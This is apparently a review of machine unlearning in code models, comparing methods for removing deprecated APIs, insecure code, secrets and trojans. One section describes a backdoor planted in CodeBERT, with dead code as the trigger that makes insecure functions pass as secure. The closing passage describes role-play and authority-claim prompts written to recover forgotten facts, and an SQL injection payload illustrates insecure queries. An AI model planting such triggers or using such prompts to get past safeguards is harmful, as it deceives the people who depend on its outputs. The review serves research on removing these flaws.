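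| Method | Deprecated, forget set, % | Deprecated, held-out, % | Replacement, held-out, % | Similarity, unrelated prompts | HumanEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.53 | 33.90 | 19.95 | – | 51.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.08 | 1.95 | 4.04 | 54.93 | 42.68 |
| Gradient difference | 5.42 | 5.06 | 35.76 | 96.33 | 51.22 |
| KL constraint | 4.02 | 3.62 | 14.40 | 71.81 | 50.61 |
| Random labels | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 15.76 | 0.61 |
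| DPO | 10.68 | 10.24 | 28.63 | 93.79 | 46.95 |
| NPO | 13.14 | 12.86 | 28.11 | 92.96 | 53.05 |
| SimNPO | 1.58 | 1.42 | 0.59 | 49.62 | 41.46 |
| PROD | 12.85 | 12.72 | 15.48 | 78.13 | 45.73 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.80 | 0.66 | 86.20 | 43.81 | 4.26 |

Random-label fine-tuning has the lowest deprecated-API rate because it left the model almost unable to write working code. The model solved one of HumanEval's 164 problems (0.61%). In an example from Liu and colleagues, four of its five completions are empty and the fifth makes no sense in context. None contains the deprecated call, so all five count as successes. A deprecated-API rate therefore means little without other measures.

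Gradient difference cut the rate of deprecated calls from 33.53% to 5.42%, and the unlearned model solved 84 HumanEval problems, one fewer than the original. After the same treatment, StarCoder2 also solved one fewer and DeepSeek-Coder solved one more. Liu and colleagues consider gradient difference the best overall trade-off, and their results support that. However, edit similarity on unrelated prompts was 87 for StarCoder2 and 83 for DeepSeek-Coder, so the method also changed a fair amount of code that had nothing to do with the forget set, which the HumanEval scores didn't reflect.

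NPO changed StarCoder2's other behavior the least of any method. The model's completions of unrelated prompts were 99.66% similar to the original's, and its HumanEval score didn't change. But it still wrote the deprecated call in about 15% of completions, four times as often as with gradient difference.

Gradient difference has an advantage in this comparison because only it and the KL constraint train on the retain set. Liu and colleagues describe NPO, SimNPO and PROD without a retain term. NPO might have done as well with the same retain examples, so the data may partly explain gradient difference's result.

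In all three models, held-out rates were close to those on the forget set, so unlearning carried over to other functions that use the same APIs. However, the split was random, so similar functions from one project could be in both sets. The comparison also does not test APIs outside the forget set.

Unlearning required modest compute. Gradient difference took 8.26 hours on average on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card and needed less than 14 GB of memory. Gradient ascent took 3.98 hours and DPO took 11.66.

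### What the models write instead

Programmers who no longer get torch.svd will want to know what the model suggests instead. The next table shows how gradient difference changed the held-out completions. The "neither" columns are 100 minus the other two rates, which slightly underestimates the true figure if some completions contain both APIs.

| Model | Deprecated, before → after, % | Replacement, before → after, % | Neither, before → after, % (arithmetic) |
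|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 33.90 → 5.06 | 19.95 → 35.76 | 46.15 → 59.18 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 28.14 → 3.77 | 14.49 → 15.14 | 57.37 → 81.09 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 30.34 → 2.30 | 16.74 → 19.59 | 52.92 → 78.11 |

On Qwen2.5-Coder, the deprecated-API rate fell, and the replacement rate rose by more than half that amount. On StarCoder2, the deprecated-API rate fell by 24 points, but the replacement rate rose by less than one point. The retain set may explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues take it from the original model's own completions, so a model that rarely wrote the official replacement gets little training on it.

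OAMR is meant to measure whether the completions with neither API still use the functions the original model would have used. Gradient difference scored 33.91% on Qwen2.5-Coder's held-out prompts. This can't be read as a loss of two thirds of the other APIs, because even a second run of the original model would score well below 100% against the first. Liu and colleagues don't report that score. If the original model uses torch.isclose in a fifth of its completions, five new completions will include it at least once only 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

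On StarCoder2, NPO scored 46.32% and gradient difference scored 47.39%. These scores may be near the ceiling, because NPO barely changed the model on unrelated prompts. Resampling the unchanged StarCoder2 might produce about the same figure.

The OAMR scores are also inconsistent in a way that resampling can't explain. Random-label fine-tuning scored 37.20% on StarCoder2 over all held-out prompts but no more than 2.26% in any of the four libraries with the most prompts. Those four libraries supply most of the prompts, so the overall average can't be that much higher than theirs. The two calculations may differ in how they treat prompts where the original model wrote no other API, for which the formula is undefined. Until this is resolved, OAMR supports only rough comparisons between methods.

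### Did the rate really start at 34%?

Choosing prompts by their results can create an apparent improvement. Suppose a model writes the old call in 5% of its completions of some prompt. That prompt has a 23% chance of passing the filter, and when it passes, an average of 22% of the five filtering completions contain the call. In five new completions from the unchanged model, the average would return to 5%, an effect called regression to the mean. If Liu and colleagues took their starting rate from the filtering completions, regression to the mean would account for part of the fall, and the held-out prompts wouldn't correct for it because they passed the same filter.

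Liu and colleagues don't say whether they sampled the original model again, but their similarity scores suggest that they did. They compare completions with a reference in which the original model wrote the deprecated call. If that reference were one of the completions behind the starting rate, one completion in five would match it perfectly, and the average similarity should drop in a new sample. On StarCoder2, the average edit similarity instead rose slightly, from 37.89 before unlearning to 38.95 after NPO. This isn't proof, since NPO could also have made the completions more alike.

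The worst case can be estimated. For Qwen2.5-Coder, 9.2% of the candidate prompts passed the filter, and the starting rate was about 34%. If the probability of the old call varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a common assumption for such data, those two numbers imply that new completions from the unchanged model would contain the call about 24% of the time. Gradient difference would then have cut the rate from 24% to 5%, still a large effect. NPO's result would weaken more, with a fall to 13% from 24% instead of from 34%. Running the original model again on the same prompts would measure the actual starting rate.

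The filter also makes deprecated calls look more common than they are. It kept only 9.2% of the 65,596 candidate prompts, and the model wrote deprecated calls in 34% of its completions of those. That is just over 3% of completions across all candidates, plus any deprecated calls the model would write if it completed the rejected prompts again. Liu and colleagues chose prompts where unlearning had something to remove, which is sensible for comparing methods but doesn't measure how much a typical user would benefit.

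### Harder libraries and later deprecations

The overall rates hide large differences between libraries. This table shows how often the models still wrote deprecated calls on held-out prompts after unlearning with gradient difference. Before unlearning, every rate was between 25% and 36%.

| Library | Qwen2.5-Coder, % | StarCoder2, % | DeepSeek-Coder, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 21.16 | 13.97 | 16.19 |
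| scikit-learn | 18.11 | 11.71 | 8.77 |
| PyTorch | 5.46 | 4.06 | 2.38 |
| TensorFlow | 2.40 | 1.82 | 0.54 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that SciPy's APIs are harder to unlearn, but the amount of training data may matter just as much. SciPy's rates for Qwen2.5-Coder are all multiples of 1/345, which implies 69 held-out prompts with five completions each. The same calculation gives 73 prompts for StarCoder2 and 42 for DeepSeek-Coder. For scikit-learn, it gives 57 to 74. The forget set has nearly the same mix of libraries, so SciPy and scikit-learn each supplied only 2–4% of the training examples, while PyTorch and TensorFlow supplied most of the rest. These two smaller libraries have the highest remaining rates in all three models. A developer who cares about SciPy could add more SciPy prompts and see whether the gap closes.

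Liu and colleagues also compared APIs deprecated before a model's training cutoff with APIs deprecated after it. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2's deprecated-API rate, averaged over forget and held-out prompts, was 3.47% for the earlier group and 16.01% for the later group. DeepSeek-Coder's rates were 1.67% and 12.22%. StarCoder2's replacement rate was also lower for the later group, at 2.26% compared with 15.42%, while DeepSeek-Coder's replacement rates were much closer, at 17.39% and 19.68%. Qwen2.5-Coder had no APIs in the later group.

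Their explanation is that the later group was still current when the training data ended. The data contained these calls as normal, valid code and showed little or none of the shift towards the replacements. For APIs deprecated before the cutoff, the data could already include the shift from the old call to the new one, so unlearning reinforces a change the model has partly learned. This is plausible, but the later group has only three APIs for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, so one or two that are hard to unlearn could produce most of the difference. A lack of examples is not the obvious cause, because the later APIs had as many forget prompts per API as the earlier ones, or slightly more.

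Gradient difference worked least well when a library had changed after the model was trained. If this pattern holds, unlearning is less promising for its most obvious use, which is patching an existing model after such a change.

### CURE and prompts from old code

All of MUDAPIBench's prompts come from functions whose programmers used the new API. Tran and colleagues built their forget set mainly from Wang and colleagues' outdated contexts, where the programmer had used the old API. They kept these prompts whether or not the model wrote the deprecated call, so selection hardly affects their starting rates. Before unlearning, their four models wrote the deprecated call in 22.7% to 63.0% of completions on the forget set.

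These are their results for StarCoder2-3B on the forget set:

| | Deprecated, % | Replacement, % | Neither, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.4 | 7.2 | 35.4 |
| PROD | 11.7 | 18.6 | 69.7 |
| CURE with PROD | 4.2 | 51.6 | 44.2 (arithmetic) |

PROD removed most of the deprecated calls but usually substituted something other than the official replacement. CURE's contrastive term lowered the deprecated-API rate further and nearly tripled the replacement rate. On CodeGen-2B, the replacement rate rose from 11.9% with PROD to 37.6% with CURE.

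The two groups disagree about how to treat a completion that uses neither API. Tran and colleagues call it a mismatch and count it as a failure. Liu and colleagues consider it a possible alternative solution that unlearning should leave alone. Which view is right depends on the call, because torch.norm often has several sensible alternatives and torch.svd has hardly any. Counting these completions doesn't show which are good alternatives and which are broken code.

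The figures in the table come from the prompts the models trained on. To test the models on new prompts, Tran and colleagues used only up-to-date contexts, where the original models wrote the deprecated call 4.9% to 10.8% of the time. If a model still wrote the old call on some up-to-date prompts, they had also moved some of those prompts into its forget set, which made the remaining test easier. All methods lowered the rate of deprecated calls on the new prompts. On StarCoder2-3B, PROD raised the replacement rate by 30.4% relative to the original model, and CURE raised it by 40.3%.

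Neither study measures the deprecated-API rate on unseen prompts from old code. Models chose the old API most often on such prompts in Wang and colleagues' study, and a programmer who maintains an old project will send them frequently.

Models unlearned with CURE lost some general coding ability. On HumanEval, StarCoder2-3B fell from 18.03% to 14.51% with PROD alone and to 15.23% with CURE and PROD together. CodeLlama-7B fell from 29.88% to 25.38% with PROD alone and to 27.32% with both. CURE therefore recovered part of the loss in each model. PROD alone lowered StarCoder2-3B's score by almost a fifth, though Tran and colleagues describe the degradation as minor. The original StarCoder2-3B scores 18.03% in their tests and 31.71% in Liu and colleagues', so only comparisons within each study are safe.

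### Why the studies rank PROD differently

Jiang and colleagues report that PROD performs best of the methods they tested, while Liu and colleagues, who measured something different, rank it well below gradient difference.

For deprecated APIs, Jiang and colleagues used VersiCode, a collection of code snippets labelled with library versions. They picked a middle release of each package and treated every API call from before that release as deprecated, even if its maintainers had never retired it. They then trained CodeLlama-7B to forget the older calls and tested it on the newer ones, with a valid version number in the prompt. The forgetting score was the share of cases in which the model wrote exactly the right current API, so it doesn't measure how often the model still writes old calls in the situations where it used to.

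Their summary measure, the Pareto dominance ratio, combines this score with HumanEval. It is the share of rivals that a method dominates, meaning that the method is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. PROD reached 58.0%, NPO 51.6%, gradient ascent 31.5% and DPO 20.6%. FLAT, which trains a model towards a fixed refusal, scored zero. A single comparison with four rivals could only give a multiple of 25%, so these figures must be averages over several checkpoints or runs. PROD's lead over NPO is small, and much smaller than the lead Jiang and colleagues found on copyrighted or insecure code.

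They did not test gradient difference. Under their dominance rule, gradient difference dominates PROD on all three models in Liu and colleagues' forget-set and HumanEval results. PROD removes more deprecated calls than NPO but solves fewer HumanEval problems, so it doesn't dominate NPO on any of the models.

The two studies also used different training settings. Jiang and colleagues searched over five learning rates for every method and trained for ten epochs. Liu and colleagues took settings from earlier studies and trained adapters for five epochs. Settings that suit one loss may not suit another, so PROD's poor results could be partly due to tuning.

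SimNPO and PROD ranked differently in two test setups. In Tran and colleagues' tests, SimNPO removed fewer deprecated calls than PROD, with a relative reduction on CodeGen-2B of at most 73.1%, compared with up to 96.8% for PROD. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Coder, SimNPO removed more, 96% on held-out prompts compared with 62% for PROD. The tests used different β values for SimNPO (0.1 for Tran and colleagues, 1 for Liu and colleagues), as well as different models and prompts. Developers should test a method on their own model before choosing it based on either ranking.

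### Editing the model towards the replacement

AdaLoRA-L, the editing method that Lin and colleagues developed for deprecated APIs, uses gradients to find the layers that matter most for a particular API, then trains only those layers to produce the official replacement. It had the best API results of any method on Liu and colleagues' forget sets. Averaged over the three models, 0.56% of completions used the deprecated call and 68.04% used the replacement.

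It also severely damaged the models. HumanEval scores fell by an average of 89.57% relative to the original models, and DeepSeek-Coder solved no problems at all. Similarity on unrelated prompts was between 44 and 59. The edited Qwen2.5-Coder would put torch.linalg.svd in the right place, but it had nearly lost the ability to write a short function.

Lin and colleagues concluded that AdaLoRA-L updates a model without disrupting other API behaviour. The number of edits may explain why Liu and colleagues found otherwise. Tran and colleagues describe the original approach as updating the model whenever it generates a deprecated API, which is a local correction. Liu and colleagues used 2,117 to 3,043 forget examples per model, and they blame the damage on repeatedly pushing the model towards fixed replacements. Restricting the updates to certain layers doesn't help much when so many edits change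 those layers.

Rewarding the replacement can do much less damage than this. CURE also rewards it, and StarCoder2-3B lost about 16% of its HumanEval score with CURE and PROD, compared with 77% with AdaLoRA-L. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so the comparison is loose.

### A matching name and working code

The deprecated-API and replacement rates come from matching names in text. Tran and colleagues use regular expressions that also recognise common aliases, such as `np` for NumPy, but they acknowledge that this can miss calls inside wrapper functions. A missed alias would make the deprecated-API rate look too low.

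A more serious weakness of the replacement rate is that it counts a completion as a success even if it switches to torch.linalg.svd but still handles the result as if it came from torch.svd. It also counts calls that pass the new function a parameter that exists only in the old one. Liu and colleagues say that they didn't check whether the completions work in complete programs, because writing tests and setting up environments for more than 15,000 examples would have taken too much work. That is understandable, but even a few hundred executable examples would show how often the replacement calls work correctly.

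HumanEval runs the code, but its problems are short, self-contained functions that rarely need NumPy or PyTorch. A model could keep its HumanEval score while getting worse at the library code that the forget set comes from.

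## Whether unlearning works on insecure code

A script can find torch.svd by name, but most unsafe calls are unsafe only in some programs. This makes it harder to choose what the model should forget and to measure whether it has forgotten it.

### One database call, safe and unsafe

Suppose a Python program looks up a visitor's name in a database. Python's sqlite3 module runs queries through a method called `execute`, and the simplest way to write the query is to join the name into the string:

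`cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")`

If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `name = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. That is true for every row, so the program returns the whole table. Security researchers call this SQL injection. The safe version has a question mark in the query and passes the name separately, as a bound parameter:

`cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`

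The database now treats whatever the visitor typed as a name, and finds no such user.

To stop a model from writing the unsafe version, a developer might ban the name `execute` or, more narrowly, ban joining strings inside the call. The table shows which programs each rule would catch.

| Program | Safe? | Ban on `execute` | Ban on joining strings inside `execute` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound parameter, as above | Yes | Caught | Allowed |
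| Visitor's name joined inside the call, as above | No | Caught | Caught |
| `cur.execute("SELECT * FROM " + table)`, with `table` from a fixed list in the program | Yes | Caught | Caught |
| Visitor's name joined into `q` ten lines earlier, then `cur.execute(q)` | No | Caught | Allowed |
| The same `q`, then `pandas.read_sql(q, conn)` | No | Allowed | Allowed |

The ban on the name flags two safe programs and misses an unsafe one, while the narrower rule flags one safe program and misses two unsafe ones. The third program has to join strings because a bound parameter can't represent a table name.

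The safety of other calls also depends on context. For `pickle.load`, it depends on where the file came from. For `yaml.load`, which reads configuration files, it depends on an argument. `Loader=yaml.SafeLoader` produces only plain data, while `Loader=yaml.UnsafeLoader` lets the file create arbitrary Python objects. Opening a file at a path chosen by a visitor is safe if an earlier line checks that the path stays inside the right folder.

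A few calls are unsafe no matter how a program uses them. `tempfile.mktemp` is almost always unsafe, so a developer can treat it like a deprecated call and use the methods and measurements from the previous sections.

### Forgetting one version of a flaw

For a deprecated API, unlearning lowers the probability of one name. For an insecure pattern, the relevant quantity is a sum over every unsafe completion of the prompt:

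P(unsafe | x) = Σ P(y | x), over all y in U(x),

where U(x) is the set of completions that create the flaw. A forget set contains only some members of U(x), and lowering their probability can raise that of the others.

Suppose a model has reached the point where the name goes into the query. The probability is 0.40 that it joins strings with a plus sign, 0.20 that it uses a Python f-string, 0.10 that it uses the older percent-sign formatting, and 0.30 that it binds a parameter. The first three options are open to injection, so P(unsafe) is 0.70. These numbers are invented, and the example treats each choice as a single token.

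PROD's target removes the forgotten token and redistributes its probability. If the forget set contains only the plus-sign version, the target becomes 0.60 for the bound parameter and 0.40 for the formatted string. The model would never write the plus-sign version again, but 40% of its completions would still be unsafe.

Adding the other two versions to the forget set doesn't help. PROD builds each target from the original model and removes only that example's token, so the target for the formatted-string example still gives the plus sign a probability of 0.57. If all three examples share a prompt, the best fit is the average of their targets, which gives the bound parameter a probability of 0.45 and the unsafe versions a combined 0.55. A developer could fix this by removing every unsafe token from every target, but would need a list of the unsafe tokens for each position.

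It is also unclear what deleting an insecure pattern would mean. A model either has or hasn't learned the name torch.svd, but code vulnerable to SQL injection combines two skills every code model needs, joining strings and running queries. A model that had never seen a vulnerable query could still write one, because the flaw is a missing precaution.

### PROD's insecure-code task

There is much less evidence on unlearning insecure code than on unlearning deprecated APIs. Three research groups have tested unlearning on deprecated APIs, using at least five models, and two of the groups also used prompts from outside the forget set. The closest equivalent for insecure code is a single task in Jiang and colleagues' PROD study, tested on one model, CodeLlama-7B.

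The forget set comes from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark in Meta's Purple Llama project. It has 1,916 snippets of open-source code in eight programming languages, covering 50 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. Jiang and colleagues combine all 50 in one result, which could hide large differences between types, such as a dangerous function name and an injection flaw.

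To make sure CodeLlama had memorised these snippets before unlearning, the researchers trained it on them for ten epochs, mixed with about nine times as much other code. They skipped this step for deprecated APIs, which the model had mostly learned already. The insecure-code result therefore measures how well a method removes something the model has just learned, which may well be easier than removing something it learned from many thousands of repositories.

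The forgetting score is the average of two scores for the unlearned model's most likely continuation of the code before each flaw. One is 1 − BLEU, which rises as the wording moves away from the vulnerable original. The other is the pass rate in CyberSecEval's static analyser, which looks for insecure lines without running the code.

They then combined this score with HumanEval in the Pareto dominance ratio, as they did for deprecated APIs. PROD scored 70.4%, NPO 24.5%, gradient ascent 13.3%, FLAT 6.1% and DPO 0%. PROD's ratio is almost three times NPO's on insecure code, whereas it was only about an eighth higher on deprecated APIs.

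Code length may explain much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues found that models lost more general coding ability when they unlearned longer pieces of code, and the insecure snippets are longer than the API calls. PROD's lead could therefore come largely from keeping the model usable. This is consistent with their human evaluation, in which three volunteers with programming experience preferred PROD's output to each competing method's in 76–92% of comparisons across all three tasks, commonly because the other models often wrote empty or messy code.

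### Why the result is hard to interpret

The dominance ratio ranks the methods but doesn't show how many insecure completions remained, and neither does the average of the two scores. A method that averages 0.85 could have 0.95 for wording and 0.75 for the analyser, which would mean a quarter of its completions still contain a detectable flaw. If the two scores were swapped, only one in twenty would.

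The wording score can also rank vulnerable code above a correct repair. The safe and unsafe queries above are identical up to the equals sign, so a correct repair still overlaps heavily with the vulnerable code, while a different injection flaw written in new words scores better. BLEU is a sensible measure for copyrighted code, where the aim is to avoid copying, but for security the analyser's pass rate alone would be more useful.

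Output containing only line breaks passes the analyser, so the pass rate should be reported alongside a benchmark such as HumanEval. An analyser that looks at individual lines can also miss an unsafe query built ten lines before the call. An exploit test would catch this by running the generated program, entering `x' OR '1'='1` and counting the rows returned. Jiang and colleagues did not run such tests.

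The test prompts come from the same 1,916 snippets as the forget set, and Jiang and colleagues describe no held-out set for this task. The experiment shows that PROD can stop CodeLlama from repeating particular vulnerable passages, but it doesn't test whether PROD makes the model write fewer injection flaws in new programs.

The PROD paper also compares PROD only with other unlearning methods, not with the obvious alternative of training the model on secure code. It cites earlier work that does this. Until someone compares the two, a developer who wants safer code has little reason to choose unlearning.

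Work on insecure hardware designs has a related data problem. A 2025 study by Liang and colleagues built its forget set from a corpus of GPT-generated code, according to Liu and colleagues' review of code unlearning. Generated code gives experimenters control, but its flaws may differ from those engineers make.

### Bugs with a known fix

Yang and Lo (2024), in *Hotfixing Large Language Models for Code*, tried to stop models from writing known bugs, specifically ordinary one-line mistakes with no particular security risk. In one Java example, the model's code searches a whole error report for a colon, while the corrected code searches only the first line. They cite earlier work in which code models wrote known bugs of this kind about twice as often as the fixes.

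Each bug comes with the line that replaced it, so there is a good completion as well as a bad one. Let G be the model's loss on the fixed code and U its loss on the buggy code. Raising U alone, which is gradient ascent on the buggy tokens, destroyed the models, and they produced neither the bugs nor the fixes. Yang and Lo instead define the loss

L_dual = ½ [G + G/(G + U)].

The second term, taken from He and Vechev's work on steering models towards secure code, always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't grow without limit as the loss in gradient ascent can. The size of its gradient with respect to U is G/(G + U)². When both losses are 1, this is 0.25. If U rises to 9 while G stays at 1, it drops to 0.01, so the term has little further effect once the buggy code has become unlikely.

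They tested two CodeGen models, with 350 million and 2 billion parameters. In the best cases, buggy completions fell by 50.47%, leaving about half, and fixed ones rose by 108.42%. Prompting the unchanged model with a comment that describes the correct code had less effect. In earlier work they cite, this lowered buggy completions from the smaller model by 7.58% and raised fixed ones by 13.12%.

Liu and colleagues object that Yang and Lo did not first check whether the model wrote each bug in the given context. Some of the training examples may therefore have targeted bugs the model wouldn't have written anyway.

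Yang and Lo modestly call their method a hotfix, the software term for a quick, temporary patch that hides a serious symptom. Hiding a symptom is closer to suppression than to deletion.

### What carries over from secrets and trojans

Unlearning is much more effective when the target is a fixed string. Yang and Lo also trained their models to write placeholders instead of private email addresses. Leaks from the smaller model fell by up to 99.30%, compared with at most about 50% for bugs. An email address has a recognisable form, and a placeholder is always an acceptable replacement.

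In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026) also used unlearning, to remove passwords, keys and other secrets. They scanned 5.3 million Python training files with a tool that finds secrets mainly through regular expressions, and found sensitive content in about 18% of them. Their method, CodeEraser, applies gradient ascent to the secret and ordinary training to the code around it, with a KL term to limit other changes. *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (2025) addresses the same problem using synthetic secrets.

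CodeEraser reduced the share of secret tokens that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder predicted correctly from 96.26% to 8.49%. The model solved 61.65% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 61.07% before unlearning. Gradient ascent on the whole sample reduced the HumanEval score to 40.67%. These experiments removed 32 samples at a time by default, far fewer than the 1,916 in PROD's task.

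The selective loss should also work on insecure code whenever a developer can mark the tokens that make it unsafe. Marking them is easy for a password and fairly easy for a dangerous argument such as `yaml.UnsafeLoader`. It is much harder when the flaw is a missing check, because there are no tokens to mark.

Chu and colleagues also have a natural point at which to stop unlearning, because they count a secret as forgotten once the model predicts it no better than code it has never seen. There is no such point for insecure patterns, because a model can use its general knowledge of Python to predict an injection flaw it has never seen quite well.

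Trojans, another fixed target, are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model through its training data and activates with a trigger. In *Unlearning Trojans in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Hussain and colleagues (2024) trained CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter model, to classify C functions as secure or insecure. The trigger was dead code, lines that have no effect on the program. When an insecure function contained the trigger, the model classified it as secure 86.75% of the time. Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples reduced this rate to zero.

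The experimenters knew exactly which examples to use because they had planted the trigger, but a developer who wants to remove injection flaws from a model doesn't have a list of examples to use.

### Forgetting flaws and finding them

Developers also use code models to review and repair code, and unlearning a flaw can make a model worse at finding and fixing it. To repair a vulnerable query, the model often has to write it out, because a patch in the standard diff format repeats the old line with a minus sign before adding the new one. If unlearning has pushed the probability of the old line towards zero, the model may get the patch wrong.

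The more thoroughly a developer removes a flaw from a model, the more they risk the model's ability to find that flaw in code. If unlearning only suppresses the flaw, the model might still recognize it, because writing a vulnerable query and answering a question about one are different tasks, and the forget set contains only examples of the first. Deletion would remove the knowledge that both tasks use.

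None of these studies measured the conflict directly. Jiang and colleagues measured general ability with HumanEval, which doesn't test whether a model can find or fix vulnerabilities.

Kazemi and colleagues' trojan experiment gives some incidental evidence, because their model was used to find defects. Before unlearning, a model trained on clean data classified 60.51% of functions correctly. After gradient ascent removed the trojan, accuracy was 46.23%, worse than random guessing. They also added elastic weight consolidation, a penalty of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)² on each weight, where θ₀,ᵢ is the weight's value before unlearning and Fᵢ estimates how much the model's performance depends on that weight. This raised accuracy to 47.66% at best. Stopping gradient ascent early kept accuracy at 57.10%, but the trojan still worked 38.96% of the time.

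A simpler explanation than lost knowledge is that the model may now answer "insecure" for every function. The poisoned examples were labelled "secure", so gradient ascent on them pushed the model towards answering "insecure". If it always gives that answer, the trojan never succeeds, and accuracy equals the share of test functions that are defective. That would fit both the zero and the 46%, though Kazemi and colleagues don't break the answers down by class.

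A fair test of the conflict would give the original and unlearned models the same matched pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and ask which function in each pair is vulnerable. With pairs, a model can't improve its score by calling everything insecure.

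## Whether the effect holds when the prompt changes

Unlearning trains a model on a few thousand prompts to avoid a call. Developers will send it different prompts, and a small change could bring the call back. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes between tests that prompt for the unwanted output in the standard way, tests that prompt for it in another form, and tests that use a search to find a way to recover it. Developers vary the form of their prompts a great deal in ordinary programming, even when they aren't trying to recover a deprecated call such as torch.svd.

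### Six changes to a coding prompt

The table lists six changes that a code model will encounter in normal use and shows how far the three studies of deprecated APIs cover them.

| Change | Example | Coverage in the three studies |
|---|---|---|
| New surrounding function | Image compression instead of a least-squares fit | Held-out contexts in two studies |
| Renamed variables | `A` becomes `user_ratings` | Not tested separately |
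| Import alias | `import torch as th`, so the call becomes `th.svd` | Not tested separately |
| Request in words | A sentence asking for a PyTorch function that returns singular values | Not tested |
| Pinned old version | `torch==1.6.0` in the project's dependency file | Current versions only |
| Old code or documentation in the prompt | A file that already calls `torch.svd` twice | Old code, on training prompts only |

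Renaming variables can change what a model writes next, even though the program still does the same thing. Wang and colleagues found that old and new code use quite different names, so a rename could make a modern function look old.

Training on most forget examples lowers the probability of `svd` after `torch.`, but the effect may not carry over to `th.` when the prompt contains `import torch as th`. If it doesn't, the model can still write `th.svd`, and a script that searches only for `torch.svd` will miss those calls and overstate how well the unlearning worked.

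Of the prompt types, a natural-language request differs most from the forget set, which consists of half-written functions. The model has to plan the function itself, including which library calls to use.

In a project pinned to an old version of PyTorch, torch.svd may be the right call. Jiang and colleagues named a library version in their deprecated-API prompts, but the current API was always valid for that version. Their test therefore can't show whether the unlearned model would use the old call when a project needs it.

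### Remembering a call or copying it

Old code in a prompt can lead a model to produce torch.svd again after unlearning in two ways. The model can copy the name if it appears in the prompt. It can also infer from the code that the project is old and produce calls that are common in old projects. Only the second case shows that the weights still hold the knowledge.

Replacing a function's name with an invented one can separate recall from copying. A tester takes a file that calls torch.svd twice, cuts it off just before a third call, and counts how often the model writes torch.svd. The tester then repeats the test with every torch.svd changed to an invented name, such as torch.spectra. Models can't have memorized a function that doesn't exist, so the rate for torch.spectra measures copying alone. Suppose the model writes torch.svd in 60% of completions and torch.spectra in 55%. Recall then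 adds about 5 points. The true figure could be even lower, because models may be less likely to copy an unfamiliar name.

Another version of the test keeps the file's old style, including other outdated calls such as torch.lstsq, but removes every mention of torch.svd. If the model still writes torch.svd, it has either remembered the name or guessed it. A control model never trained on torch.svd would show how often a model guesses the name correctly.

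A programmer sees the same outdated suggestion whether the model recalled it from training or copied it from the prompt, but the remedies differ. Unlearning can remove recall. Training a model not to copy would teach it to ignore the code in the prompt, which is a problem when a project depends on an old version.

### What held-out contexts test

Liu and colleagues require held-out prompts to differ from the forget prompts in syntax and meaning, but the original model must still be able to write the same deprecated call in response. The unlearned models used deprecated APIs at similar rates on both sets, which shows that they hadn't merely learned to treat particular functions differently.

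However, the held-out prompts, like the forget prompts, are unfinished Python functions from up-to-date code. The surrounding function and its variable names also change together, so if the rate were higher on some prompts, it would be unclear which change was responsible. Some APIs have no held-out prompts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the forget set covers 81 APIs and the held-out set covers 70. For StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder, the held-out set covers seven fewer APIs than the forget set.

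Studies of unlearning in prose have made more controlled comparisons using TOFU, the benchmark of facts about invented authors. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) unlearns facts in one language and tests the same facts in another, so that only the language changes. *Cascade* (2026) tests each of 400 facts with eleven prompts, including the original question, a paraphrase, indirect questions and partial clues. The equivalent for code would be several versions of one unfinished function, each with a single change, such as renamed variables or a different import. Comparing the deprecated-API rate between versions would isolate the effect of each change.

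### PROD's prefix test

Jiang and colleagues tested the robustness of PROD and four other methods on copyrighted code, not on deprecated APIs. They used each method to make CodeLlama-7B forget 100 source files, then prompted the unlearned models with opening passages of various lengths from those files and measured how closely the continuations matched the originals. PROD's continuations scored about 0.05 on the BLEU scale, where 1 means identical wording, and every other method's scored above 0.3.

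Prompting a model with the opening of a forgotten file tests recall, because the opening doesn't contain the text that follows. But it is only a mild change of prompt. During unlearning, PROD computes its target for each token from the true tokens before it, so the model has already been trained on this kind of prompt.

The large gap between PROD and the other methods may also come from how the researchers chose which models to test. They tested only checkpoints that kept at least 60% of the original coding ability, which sensibly excludes models that resist because they are broken. But in their own preliminary study, models trained with the other methods had lost more than 60% of that ability by the time they had forgotten the files well. The rule would exclude those checkpoints and leave ones that had forgotten less. If so, the prefix test mostly repeats the earlier finding that PROD damages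 the model less, and adds little about how PROD performs on unfamiliar prompts.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to API calls. Copying a long file requires many correct tokens in a row, so unlearning can disrupt it at many points, whereas completing `torch.` to `torch.svd` takes only a token or two.

### Recovering facts about invented authors

Researchers have tested changed prompts much more thoroughly on facts in prose than on code. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared six unlearning methods on TOFU. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then made it forget some of those authors (publicised in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, 30 November 2026).

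Two of the methods steer the model through its input without changing its weights. These did badly even on plain questions once the forget set grew to 10 or 20 authors, so the researchers ran the harder test only on the other four: NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). AltPO penalises the old answer and rewards plausible alternatives, while RMU changes the model's internal activations on the forgotten material.

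The harder test covered two authors and 40 questions. A separate language model wrote eight types of prompts, including role-play, claims of authority, hypothetical framing, multiple choice and text to complete. It revised the prompts that failed. Another model, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

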